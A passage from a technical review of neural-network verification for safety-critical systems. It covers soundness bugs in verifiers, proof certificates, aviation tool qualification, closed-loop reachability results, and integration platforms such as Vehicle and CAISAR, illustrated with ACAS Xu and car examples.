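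The two goals conflict, so the designers then attack each network much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a separate collection of attacks. They keep only the counterexamples that these attacks fail to find. In the two networks they examined more closely, the average distance from a counterexample to a correctly classified input was 0.00026 in a region 1 unit wide and 0.00073 in a region 0.4 units wide. They also include ordinary instances, so that a developer cannot pass with a tool that never reports a proof.

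The result was 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues found false proofs from three of the four verifiers they tested:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, permitted change 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, permitted change 0.5 | 9 | 6 or 9 | 3 or 9 | 0 |
| Tanh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
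| Transformer, one input channel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Transformer, three input channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The table gives the number of false proofs. Where it gives two figures, one comes from splitting the inputs and the other from splitting the activation functions. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou had no false proofs, but PyRAT could not read the transformers and that version of Marabou no longer supported them.

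The mistakes by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools used to calculate bounds. The bug affected average pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its average. The library's method was correct only for blocks that do not overlap. The blocks in these networks overlapped, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool used the commercial optimiser Gurobi, but did not find the exact cause.

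This weakens a common argument for running several verifiers, that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. An engineer who ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the average pooling networks could have got the same false proof from both. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA, and several other tools use Gurobi, so agreement between two tools is weak evidence that a result is correct until someone has checked what code they share.

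The α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition's version of SoundnessBench. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found no counterexamples and reported 18 false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team knew how the counterexamples had been hidden, so its perfect score should be treated with some caution. But Zhou and colleagues, who include members of the team, also published the bug in α,β-CROWN.

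SAT ReLU, the set of 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, has known answers too. SobolBox made 33 errors on it in 2025. It proved none of the 50 properties that hold, so most of these errors were probably invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. In 2026 CORA proved all 50 and found counterexamples for 49 of the other 50, with one error.

ACT includes a check that takes less computation and doesn't need known answers. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the bounds it has calculated. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, suppose a bug led the verifier to conclude that z₁ = x₁ + x₂ is never more than 1. Running the network on x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives z₁ = 2, which exposes the bug. As with any test, passing this check doesn't prove that the verifier is free of errors.

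### What a proof certificate contains

A certificate lets a user check a particular answer without trusting the program that found it. In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. To prove that y ≤ 2.5, the verifier split the problem into three cases and had to show that y > 2.5 is impossible in each.

Take the case in which the number entering the first ReLU is negative, where the straight-line bound gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. A counterexample in this case would have to meet four inequalities, written here with all the unknowns on the left:

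| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −y < −2.5 | The property, negated | 1 |
| y − x₁/2 + x₂/2 ≤ 1 | The network | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | The input limits | 1/2 |
| −x₂ ≤ 1 | The input limits | 1/2 |

Multiplying each line by its multiplier and adding the results cancels every unknown. The left side becomes 0 and the right side becomes −2.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. This gives 0 < −0.5, which is false, so no input can meet all four inequalities, and the four multipliers are the certificate of that. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions, even when finding them takes a long search.

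The other two cases work in the same way:

| Case | Bound from the network | Multipliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU on, second off | y ≤ x₁ + x₂ | 1 each for −y < −2.5, the bound, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 < −0.5 |
| Both ReLUs on | y ≤ 2x₁ | 1 for −y < −2.5, 1 for the bound, 2 for x₁ ≤ 1 | 0 < −0.5 |

The complete proof is a tree. At the top, it divides on whether the first ReLU is on or off, and the "on" branch divides again on the second ReLU. Each of the three ends, or leaves, has its own multipliers. The checker has to confirm that

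- every division covers both possibilities for the same ReLU
- each inequality follows from the network, the property or the choices that lead to that leaf
- no inequality has a negative multiplier
- the total at each leaf is a contradiction.

The straight-line bound also needs a justification, because it is valid only if the input to the second ReLU, x₁ − x₂, stays between −2 and 2. This follows directly from the input limits. In a deeper network, each layer's bounds depend on the previous layer's, so the proof needs a chain of smaller certificates.

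If a bug makes the verifier produce the wrong multipliers, the unknowns will not cancel and the checker will reject the proof. The engineer then gets no answer rather than a false one. The verifier can be as complicated as its developers like, because only the checker has to be correct for its answers to be trusted.

### Marabou's proofs and a verified checker

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou. Their certificates list multipliers only for the network's equations. The checker adds up the equations and uses the known range of each unknown to show that the total cannot be zero. For instance, when both ReLUs are on, the equation is 2x₁ − y = 0. With x₁ at most 1 and y above 2.5, the left side is less than −0.5, so it cannot be zero. Small rounding errors in the multipliers usually do not invalidate the proof,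 because they change the total only slightly.

The proof also contains a short justification for each new bound Marabou derives during its search. Isac and colleagues found that Marabou could produce proofs in almost all cases on the ACAS Xu networks, with little extra running time.

A checker can also have bugs, and the one supplied with Marabou used ordinary floating-point numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote another in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. Their checker calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. They also proved in Imandra that the checking method is correct, including the form of Farkas's lemma that it depends on. The new checker is slower, because exact fractions can grow to many digits.

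A rough calculation for ACAS Xu shows how large a proof could be and how long it could take to check. Each network has 305 nodes after the inputs (300 ReLUs and five outputs), so a leaf needs up to 305 multipliers, or about 2.4 kilobytes at eight bytes each. A proof with a million leaves would take up 2.4 gigabytes, before counting the justifications for intermediate bounds. Adding up the equations for one leaf takes about 13,000 multiplications, one for each weight, so at a billion multiplications a second the checker would finish a million leaves in about 13 seconds. If exact fractions were 300 times slower, it would need a little over an hour, which is still acceptable for evidence that a manufacturer produces once per network.

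### Proofs from other verifiers

Zhou and colleagues object that proof production of this kind works only with the verifier it was built for. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) address this in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* with a format called an activation pattern tree, which records which ReLUs are on or off in each branch. Any verifier that splits on ReLUs can produce one, however it calculates bounds. They tested their checker on 400 problems with 16 networks.

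Proofs that record only the tree of splits are much smaller. A tree with a million leaves has 999,999 splits, and two bytes are enough to name one of 300 ReLUs, so the tree fits in about two megabytes. But it contains no multipliers, so the checker has to prove that each leaf is impossible. That takes an optimisation solver, which is a far larger program than one that adds up inequalities, so there is more software to trust unless the solver also supplies multipliers that a simpler program can check.

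Some verifiers first replace a large network with a smaller one that is easier to analyse. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) split the proof for such tools into two parts. One shows that the smaller network meets the property, and the other shows that this result carries over to the original.

Ladner and colleagues describe requiring a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer as a longer-term goal for the competition. This requirement would settle cases like ACT's 200 transformer proofs. It would be hardest to meet for tools that work with functions such as softmax, because a list of on-or-off choices does not describe a curved function and Farkas's lemma covers only linear inequalities. The checker would also need proved linear bounds for each of these functions.

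### Tool qualification under DO-330

Aviation already has a procedure, called tool qualification, for showing the authority that a tool can be relied on for a stated use. DO-178C requires it when a tool eliminates, shortens or automates a required step and nobody verifies the tool's output. A manufacturer would therefore have to qualify a verifier if it replaced its tests of Property 3 with the verifier's proof, but not if it still ran all its tests and used the verifier only to look for extra counterexamples.

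A companion standard, DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe), sets out the work for five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on what harm an error in the tool could do and on the design assurance level of the software:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
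| Automates a check, and its result also justifies dropping some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Automates a check only | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator such as ACETONE can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a verifier can only miss one that is already there. A verifier therefore needs TQL-5 if its proof only replaces tests of the same property. At level A or B, it would need TQL-4 if the manufacturer also used the proof to justify leaving out something else, such as conventional code that guards against a bad output. The first issue of ED-324 stops at level C, so if it keeps the existing rules for tools, a verifier will need only TQL-5 in either case.

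At TQL-5, the manufacturer documents what it needs the tool to do, which computers and kinds of input it will use, and the tool's known limitations. It then tests the tool against this description and records the exact version. It does not have to show how the developers wrote the tool. TQL-4 also calls for a set of requirements for the tool itself and tests against them, which usually need the developers' help. TQL-1 requires much the same evidence as level A software, including MC/DC. If the manufacturer claims credit for a proof under DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, it must also justify the method's soundness.

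TQL-5 is affordable, but it may be too weak for a program as complicated as a verifier. The main requirement would be that the tool never reports a false proof, and a manufacturer could test this with SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench. But ordinary tests missed the average pooling bug in the version of α,β-CROWN prepared for the 2024 competition, and a manufacturer's own tests might have missed it too. The tools also change every year, and the manufacturer would have to repeat at least some of the tests for each new version.

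### Could a qualified checker replace a qualified verifier?

In September 2026 EASA stated that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. This matches the principle in DO-178C, and proof certificates seem to meet the condition. If a checker examines every proof, the manufacturer could use any verifier, even an AI-written one such as Vibecheck, without having to qualify it.

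In the condition, "fully" suggests that the checker must examine every proof the manufacturer relies on, not just a sample. "Independently" would presumably rule out a checker that shares the verifier's code for reading networks or calculating bounds. The word "may" leaves the decision to EASA.

The manufacturer would also have to qualify the checker, because it automates the verification of the proof. Under DO-178C the checker would probably need the same qualification level as the verifier it replaces, so at TQL-5 the manufacturer would not save much paperwork on a single project. The savings would come later, because a checker for a fixed proof format can stay the same while verifiers improve. Safety is the stronger argument for a checker, because a program that adds up inequalities is small enough for people to review and, as the work in Imandra shows, to prove correct. Nobody has proved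 a whole competition-winning verifier correct.

Even a perfect checker would leave several things unchecked, most importantly the translation of the network and the property into inequalities. If the verifier misreads an average pooling layer in the ONNX file and passes the resulting inequalities to the checker, the checker will accept a false proof. The checker must therefore read the network and property files itself. VNN-LIB 2.0 now defines exactly what a query means, but ONNX still has the loose definitions that Cordeiro and colleagues criticised, so nobody can yet prove that a checker reads the network correctly.

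A checker also accepts a correct proof of the wrong property. If someone swaps the two distance limits in Property 3, no input satisfies the query, and the certificate needs only those two limits to prove it. A manufacturer could have the checker warn about any proof that never uses the network's equations.

Exact arithmetic in the checker also does not account for rounding in the aircraft's computer, but the multipliers show the proof's margin. In the worked example, each total is 0.5 away from zero, so the same multipliers prove every limit on y above 2. A manufacturer could compare this margin with a proven limit on the rounding error.

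## Linking a proof about the network to the safety of the whole system

Even a fully checked proof of Property 3 covers only what an ACAS Xu network advises at one moment. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move and on what the system advises a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the prototype networks together with the moving aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still usually found a near collision within a minute. In one case, the system turned an aircraft that was already moving clear of an intruder approaching from behind back into the intruder's path.

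Their method starts from every possible near collision and works backwards, one second at a time, to find the situations that could have led to it. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before running the network. They checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that no near collision could occur when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof holds only for a system that rounds its inputs this way, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product. At 964 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system.

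Random simulation would probably have missed it. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters between aircraft that were also closing vertically, a batch of 1.5 million runs contained 0.07 near collisions on average, so most batches contained none.

### Three proofs in place of one

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the missing argument into steps. Write f for the network, e for the conversion of engineering quantities into the network's inputs, u for the conversion of its outputs back, and s for the surrounding program. The component that engineers install is u∘f∘e, which applies e, then f, then u. Showing that the whole system is safe takes three proofs:

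1. The network has its property: Ξ(f).
2. Any network with that property solves the engineering problem once the conversions are added: for every g, Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u∘g∘e).
3. Any component that solves the engineering problem makes the whole system safe: for every h, Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)).

Open-loop verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which analyse the network by itself, supply only the proof of Ξ(f). The last of the three proofs suits a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument written by a person. After retraining the network, developers have to repeat only the proof of Ξ(f), because the other two hold for any suitable network.

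The middle proof has to cross what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, between quantities that mean something to engineers and the numbers a network receives. Suppose that a car's sensor measures its distance r from the centre of the road, between −4 and 4 metres, and that software scales the reading to between 0 and 1:

x = (r + 4) / 8

Scaled from the correct range of −4 to 4 metres, a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If a programmer mistakenly uses a range of −5 to 5 metres, the same reading becomes 0.825, which corresponds to 2.6 metres on the correct scale. The proof about the network is still true, but the car steers as if it were 65 centimetres closer to the centre. Neither a verifier that receives only the scaled input x nor a proof assistant that works only with the reading r in metres can detect the mistake.

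Some inputs can take only certain values. A switch, for example, might be encoded as either 0 or 1. Restricting the input to those two values slows verifiers down, so users usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which matches neither position of the switch.

### Vehicle and the car in a crosswind

Cordeiro and colleagues compared eight existing tools and found that only Vehicle addressed the embedding gap. Some of these researchers also develop Vehicle, though they do not list it as having every capability in their comparison table. The user writes one specification in engineering units, including the scaling, and Vehicle translates it for training, verification and use in a proof assistant.

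Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, demonstrate this with a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a changing crosswind. At each step, the model updates four quantities:

wind′ = wind + shift
position′ = position + velocity + wind′
reading′ = position′ + error
velocity′ = velocity + controller(reading′, reading)

The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor error is at most 0.25 metres. If a is the current reading and b the previous one, the network that acts as the controller must satisfy

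|controller(a, b) + 2a − b| < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. To see why this is enough, combine the equations for two successive steps:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + controller(a, b) + shift

Each position equals its reading minus the sensor error, so

next position = (controller(a, b) + 2a − b) − 2 × current error + previous error + shift

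The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. If the car is on the road at two successive steps, it is also on the road at the next one, and therefore at every later step.

| Tool | What it receives | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow or PyTorch | A loss, which is a number that grows as the network gets further from meeting the condition | A network that is more likely to pass, but no proof |
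| Marabou | Two queries in scaled units | A proof that no permitted pair of readings breaks the condition |
| Vehicle | The condition in metres, and the scaling | The translations between the tools |
| Agda | The condition in metres, as an assumption | A proof that the car stays on the road at every step |

A simple loss would be max(0, |controller(a, b) + 2a − b| − 1.25), which is zero when the network meets the condition. For Marabou, Vehicle replaces a with 8x₀ − 4 and b with 8x₁ − 4. One way to break the condition, controller(a, b) + 2a − b ≥ 1.25, then becomes

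16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25

where y is the network's output. The user never has to read this version.

Agda never loads the network, because proof assistants work poorly with large networks. Instead, Vehicle stores Marabou's result with a hash of the network file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Each time Agda checks the proof, Vehicle compares the stored hash with the current file's hash. If developers have retrained the network, the hashes differ and the proof fails until they run Marabou again.

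Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, added support for three more proof assistants: Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The hash check works in Rocq but not yet in Isabelle/HOL or Imandra, where users must make sure themselves that the file has not changed.

The car proof still rests on several assumptions. Agda accepts Marabou's answer without a certificate, so a bug in Marabou could make the final theorem false. Vehicle's developers have proved that its translations for training and verification are correct, but at that stage they had not proved this for the translation to Agda. The proof also treats the network's arithmetic as exact and covers the car's position only once per step. The physical limits have no safety margin. If the sensor error were 0.3 metres, the same sum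 would come to 3.15 metres, and the car could leave the road.

The task is also very easy, since one line of ordinary code, controller(a, b) = b − 2a, meets the condition exactly. In the first paper on the tool, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used a network with more than 20,000 nodes, which they admitted was "complete overkill". The example is good evidence that the tools can work together, but weak evidence that engineers could find such a condition for a car in traffic.

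A medical example from 2026 is more realistic. Daggitt and colleagues trained a network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Marabou proved that the drug already in the blood plus the peak from the next dose never exceeds a safe limit. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines extends this to all future times, provided that each dose passes its peak before the next is given. The Rocq proof holds for any positive, unequal rates of absorption and elimination, but a Marabou run covers only the rates that the user enters, so a patient with different rates needs a new run. The theorem rules out only overdoses, so a network that never gave any antibiotic would satisfy it.

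### Closed-loop verification

In both examples, a person had to find a condition on the network that would make the larger proof work. Closed-loop verification tools avoid this by calculating where the system can go. The network's output changes the physical state, which in turn determines the network's next input. In a simple version with time steps of length δ,

x(t+1) = x(t) + δ · (F(x(t)) + B · u(x(t)))

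where x is the state, F describes how the system moves without commands, u is the network and B describes the effect of its commands. The tool starts with a set of initial states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to do this with the bound calculations behind α,β-CROWN. If no set touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for that number of steps.

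The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the network always commands u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The true range then halves at every step. But if a network verifier passes on only the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, the next tool has to add the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. The tools therefore have to pass on how u depends on x, as well as the range of u.

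The shape of the sets causes a further error, called the wrapping effect. If a square set of states turns by 45 degrees at each step and the tool can store only upright boxes, each box must be √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times its original width. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that directly combining network and motion analyses often made errors grow rapidly because of this effect.

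### What the tools solved in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that analyse moving systems, has a category for neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | All four tools proved it |
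| Oscillating cart, three controllers | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved all three; immrax proved two |
| Simple car model ("unicycle") | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it |
| Vertical collision avoidance | Three tools found both proofs and violations, depending on the starting conditions |
| Single pendulum | Three tools proved it; immrax found a violation |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved one; three tools found a violation with the other |
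| Aeroplane | Three tools found a violation |
| Attitude control | Three tools proved it; the report gives conflicting results for immrax |
| Quadrotor | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | All four proved the one trained to be robust; CORA and CROWN-Reach also proved the other |
| Pole balanced on a cart | No tool proved it for all starting states |
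| Spacecraft docking | No tool proved it for all starting states |

For the pole on a cart, CORA succeeded after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40%, leaving only 2.6% of the original set. The controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. In the docking benchmark, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this non-linear limit, but the margin is also tiny. In one corner of the starting set, the spacecraft starts at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach completed a proof after halving the range of starting velocities in each direction.

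None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons, and the benchmarks cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds of operation. The set of solved problems barely changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them.

The way a benchmark represents time can reverse the result. The single pendulum's controller is meant to hold each command for 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved the property for that version. immrax modelled the commands as changing continuously and found a violation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists the property as false when the pendulum's motion is also calculated in separate steps. An engineer therefore has to check that the model of time matches the device before using the result.

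The pilot's behaviour can matter just as much. In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, with the aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoids the intruder if the pilot always accelerates by the middle permitted amount. It does not avoid the intruder if the pilot always chooses the amount that brings the two aircraft closest together. The requirement covers every choice the pilot could make, but the tools checked only fixed strategies.

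Akinwande and colleagues built CLIPPER, a new tool that analyses several time steps together and so keeps the connections between them. It also splits the problem at intermediate states where the bounds are too loose. On 12 instances from the 2025 competition, in the version with separate time steps, CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold. It could not prove those for the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

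The formats for passing information between tools are also less developed than in open-loop verification. The networks mostly come as ONNX files, but the competition distributes the equations of motion as code, such as MATLAB functions, and the requirements as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest creating a standard format like VNN-LIB.

### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

A closed-loop proof still depends on evidence about sensors, software and real vehicles. Engineers combine the proof with this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy in which concrete evidence supports the lowest claims, and those claims support the ones above. Developers can use standard argument patterns for machine learning components from a framework called AMLAS, as *Enhancing Uncertainty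 Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) explains.

Take the claim that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance when the car ahead suddenly brakes. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, the safe distance in metres is 10 plus 1.4 times the car's speed in metres per second, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The competition supplies the first piece of evidence below, and a manufacturer would have to supply the rest:

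| Lower claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, the distance stays safe for five seconds | Closed-loop proofs | The car ahead brakes at about 2 metres per second squared |
| Real cars move as the model predicts | Track tests | The tests cover the roads, tyres and loads met in service |
| The sensors measure distance and speed accurately | Sensor tests in different weather | The test weather resembles real weather |
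| The car's program behaves like the verified network | A proven limit on rounding differences | The limit covers the compiler and processor in the car |
| The system responds safely outside the proof's limits | Tests of a monitor and a backup brake | The backup acts in time |

The weakest assumption is that the car ahead brakes gently, because drivers often brake harder. In an emergency on a dry road, a car can brake at around 8 metres per second squared, which would stop the car ahead within 64 metres from a speed of 32 metres per second. In the benchmark, the following car may start 79 metres behind at 30 metres per second, so it would have 143 metres to stop in. It would need to brake at more than 3 metres per second squared to avoid a crash, and the proofs do not show that the network would do so.

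The four competition proofs cannot remove this weakness, because they all use the same braking scenario. Their agreement reduces the risk from a bug in one tool but does not protect against a mistake in the equations of motion. A simulation based on those equations would contain the same mistake. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against combining evidence without checking whether the pieces could fail for the same reason and whether they cover different conditions.

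*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls combining evidence from separate components the central scientific problem, and recommends using tests to look for violations of a proof's assumptions. Test drivers in the car ahead could brake increasingly hard to find the point at which the cruise control stops keeping a safe distance. The manufacturer could then set the monitor to switch to the backup brake before that point. If the car ahead braked harder than the monitor's setting, the safety claim would rest on the evidence for the monitor and the backup brake rather than the proof about the network.

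*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework in which operating data can strengthen, weaken or reopen a claim in the assurance case. For example, recordings of cars braking harder than in any test would reopen the claim discussed here. The framework automatically updates the case when results from one of its two verification methods change, but engineers still have to link results from the other by hand.

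## Attempts to join the tools into one chain

Several groups have built platforms that pass networks, properties and results from one tool to the next. Each platform joins a few neighbouring steps, but none carries a proof all the way from a written requirement to the program in the vehicle.

### Early research systems

Chih-Hong Cheng and two colleagues released the nn-dependability-kit in 2018 at fortiss, a research institute in Munich. It arranges the evidence for a neural network used for driving in an assurance case, and supplies tools for measuring data, proving properties and monitoring the network in operation.

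Dividing 20 operating parameters into ten intervals each gives 10²⁰ possible combinations. The kit's data measure does not require data for all of them. If the data only has to contain every combination of intervals for each pair of parameters, there are 190 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 19,000 in all. A dataset can meet this target and still lack a combination of three conditions that causes a crash.

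The kit also connects the verifier to the monitor. Since no formula describes the camera images that show a road, the kit can start its proof at a late layer and assume that the layer's node values stay within the ranges seen in training. The monitor checks this assumption while the car drives, but the proof does not establish whether the earlier layers interpreted the image correctly. Audi used a proprietary version of the kit on a component for automated motorway driving.

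Vanderbilt University developed the ALC Toolchain under Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Engineers use it to model the whole system, collect data in simulation, train networks, and add monitors and an assurance case. The toolchain stores each dataset and network with a link to the experiment that produced it, so engineers can trace a network back to its data. The developers tried it on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The toolchain covers more of the lifecycle than the other research systems described here, but its links record where a result came from and do not prove that the result still holds at the next step.

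DNNV, from the University of Virginia, has a narrower purpose. In 2021, when each verifier still had its own input format, DNNV translated one network and one property into the formats of more than ten verifiers. It also simplified networks and rewrote properties so that a given verifier could accept them. Its developers report that with DNNV the verifiers could run 74% of existing benchmarks, up from 30%. Cordeiro and colleagues criticise its property language, DNNP, for lacking strong typing, which would catch mistakes such as an input of the wrong kind before the verifier runs.

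All three systems now appear dormant. VNN-LIB and ONNX have replaced much of what DNNV did, and DNNV's lead developer, David Shriver, has since entered a new verifier, Agate, in VNN-COMP.

### CAISAR

CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA-List, also offers a common front end to verifiers, and its developers still maintain it. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) argued in *CAISAR* that no single tool handles every problem efficiently, but several together can handle a growing number. They built the platform on Why3, an established system for proving ordinary programs correct. The user writes a specification in Why3's language, WhyML, and CAISAR translates it for nine tools, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and three general-purpose logic solvers.

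Another of the nine, AIMOS, does metamorphic testing. Success from AIMOS means that the network passed a set of tests, whereas success from PyRAT means that a property was proved. An engineer who uses both through the same platform therefore has to record which tool produced each result.

A CAISAR specification can refer to a dataset, which VNN-LIB does not allow even in version 2.0. The user names a file of labelled examples, sets a permitted change such as 0.01, and states once that the network must give the correct label throughout the region around each example. CAISAR then applies the requirement to every row of the file. The user no longer needs a separate script to write thousands of queries, but has to trust CAISAR's translation instead. The labels also become part of the requirement, so if somebody has labelled a pedestrian as background, the verifier will try to prove that the network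 classifies that example and everything in the region around it as background.

CAISAR can also express properties that involve calculations or several networks. It does this by moving part of the specification into the network, as the designers of some VNN-COMP benchmarks did by hand. Suppose that the scores of an old and a retrained network must never differ by more than 0.1. CAISAR builds a combined network

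g(x) = old(x) − new(x)

and asks the verifier to prove that g(x) always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. An ordinary verifier can read this query because it contains only one network.

CAISAR can translate a specification only if it can work out the length of every list of inputs in advance. It does not directly support statements that alternate between "for every" and "there is", such as "for every encounter there is a safe speed". According to *The CAISAR Platform*, the added operations, such as reading a dataset or applying a network, have no explicit definition in WhyML. The program that interprets them determines their meaning, so users have no independent definition to check it against.

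### CAISAR on ACAS Xu

The CAISAR developers tested the approach by writing the ten ACAS Xu properties in feet, radians and feet per second. The specification included the scaling, and CAISAR added it to the network. They checked each property on one network, first with the usual scaled inputs and then in engineering units. This table counts the answers in *The CAISAR Platform*:

| Tool | Scaled inputs | Engineering units |
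|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 correct | 7 correct, 3 crashes |
| Marabou | 7 correct, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | 10 crashes |
| Marabou through its Python interface | 7 correct, 1 wrong, 2 timeouts | 4 wrong, 6 timeouts |
| PyRAT | 6 correct, 4 timeouts | 2 correct, 8 timeouts |

The change of units should not affect any answer, because the two versions describe the same encounters. Marabou itself crashed because it does not support the operation that joins the five scaled inputs back into one list. The Python interface supports more operations, but it gave counterexamples to four properties that hold. CAISAR had written its numbers in 64-bit format, while the networks use 32-bit numbers, and CAISAR's developers think this may explain at least one of the wrong answers. They reported the problem to Marabou's developers.

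The wrong answers were all false counterexamples, which an engineer can expose by running the network on them. The platform also helped the developers notice the contradictions, because it let them send one specification to several tools. But only nnenum remained useful after the translation.

Much of the slowdown may be avoidable. CAISAR splits the list of inputs into single numbers, scales each one and joins them again, while verifiers work best on whole arrays. For ACAS Xu, the scaling is so simple that it can disappear into the first layer. If x is the input in engineering units, x′ the scaled input, μ the list of numbers to subtract and σ the list to divide by, then x = σx′ + μ and

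W₁x + b₁ = (W₁σ)x′ + (W₁μ + b₁)

The new weights W₁σ and biases W₁μ + b₁ give the same result with no extra operations. This would not work for a non-linear conversion, such as calculating an angle from two positions.

Properties involving more than one network were harder still to verify. One required a second network, fed with the output of a first, to still choose the right class when the first network's input changed slightly. Within an hour, nnenum and PyRAT gave no answer, and Marabou's Python interface reported that the property did not hold. The developers think Marabou "most likely" found a counterexample. All the tools timed out on a property that compared two networks.

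CAISAR can also turn a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, into a network that ordinary verifiers can read. On ten images of handwritten digits, PyRAT gave the same answers as SAVer, a specialised verifier. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per image, and SAVer took about 0.05 seconds. The developers point out that SAVer checks only robustness and no longer seems to be under active development.

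VNN-LIB 2.0 may offer a better way to compare networks, because a query can state that two networks have the same structure, whereas merging them into one network hides this. CAISAR 5.0 came out on 19 December 2025, five days after VNN-LIB 2.0, and its release notes do not mention the new version.

The notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025) list other progress. Version 4.0, from June 2025, can read quantised networks and lets other programs send CAISAR a query and collect the result. Version 5.0 adds robustness over a whole input domain and a common setting for trading precision against speed. It also fixes a bug in the conversion to ONNX from NNet, the format in which researchers first published the ACAS Xu networks. Because of the bug, a verifier could have received a wrongly converted file and produced a valid proof about a different network from the one intended.

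### MathWorks' ACAS Xu series

MathWorks sells MATLAB and Simulink, which many engineers already use to design control systems. Its *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* introduces a series of nine worked examples on ACAS Xu, included in release R2026a. The series covers more steps than CAISAR, but it begins after training and ends with simulation.

MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, the first example, imports the 45 trained networks from ONNX files. MATLAB normally treats the highest score as the best, but ACAS Xu uses the lowest, so the import function multiplies the last layer by −1. Every later property has to account for the reversed sign.

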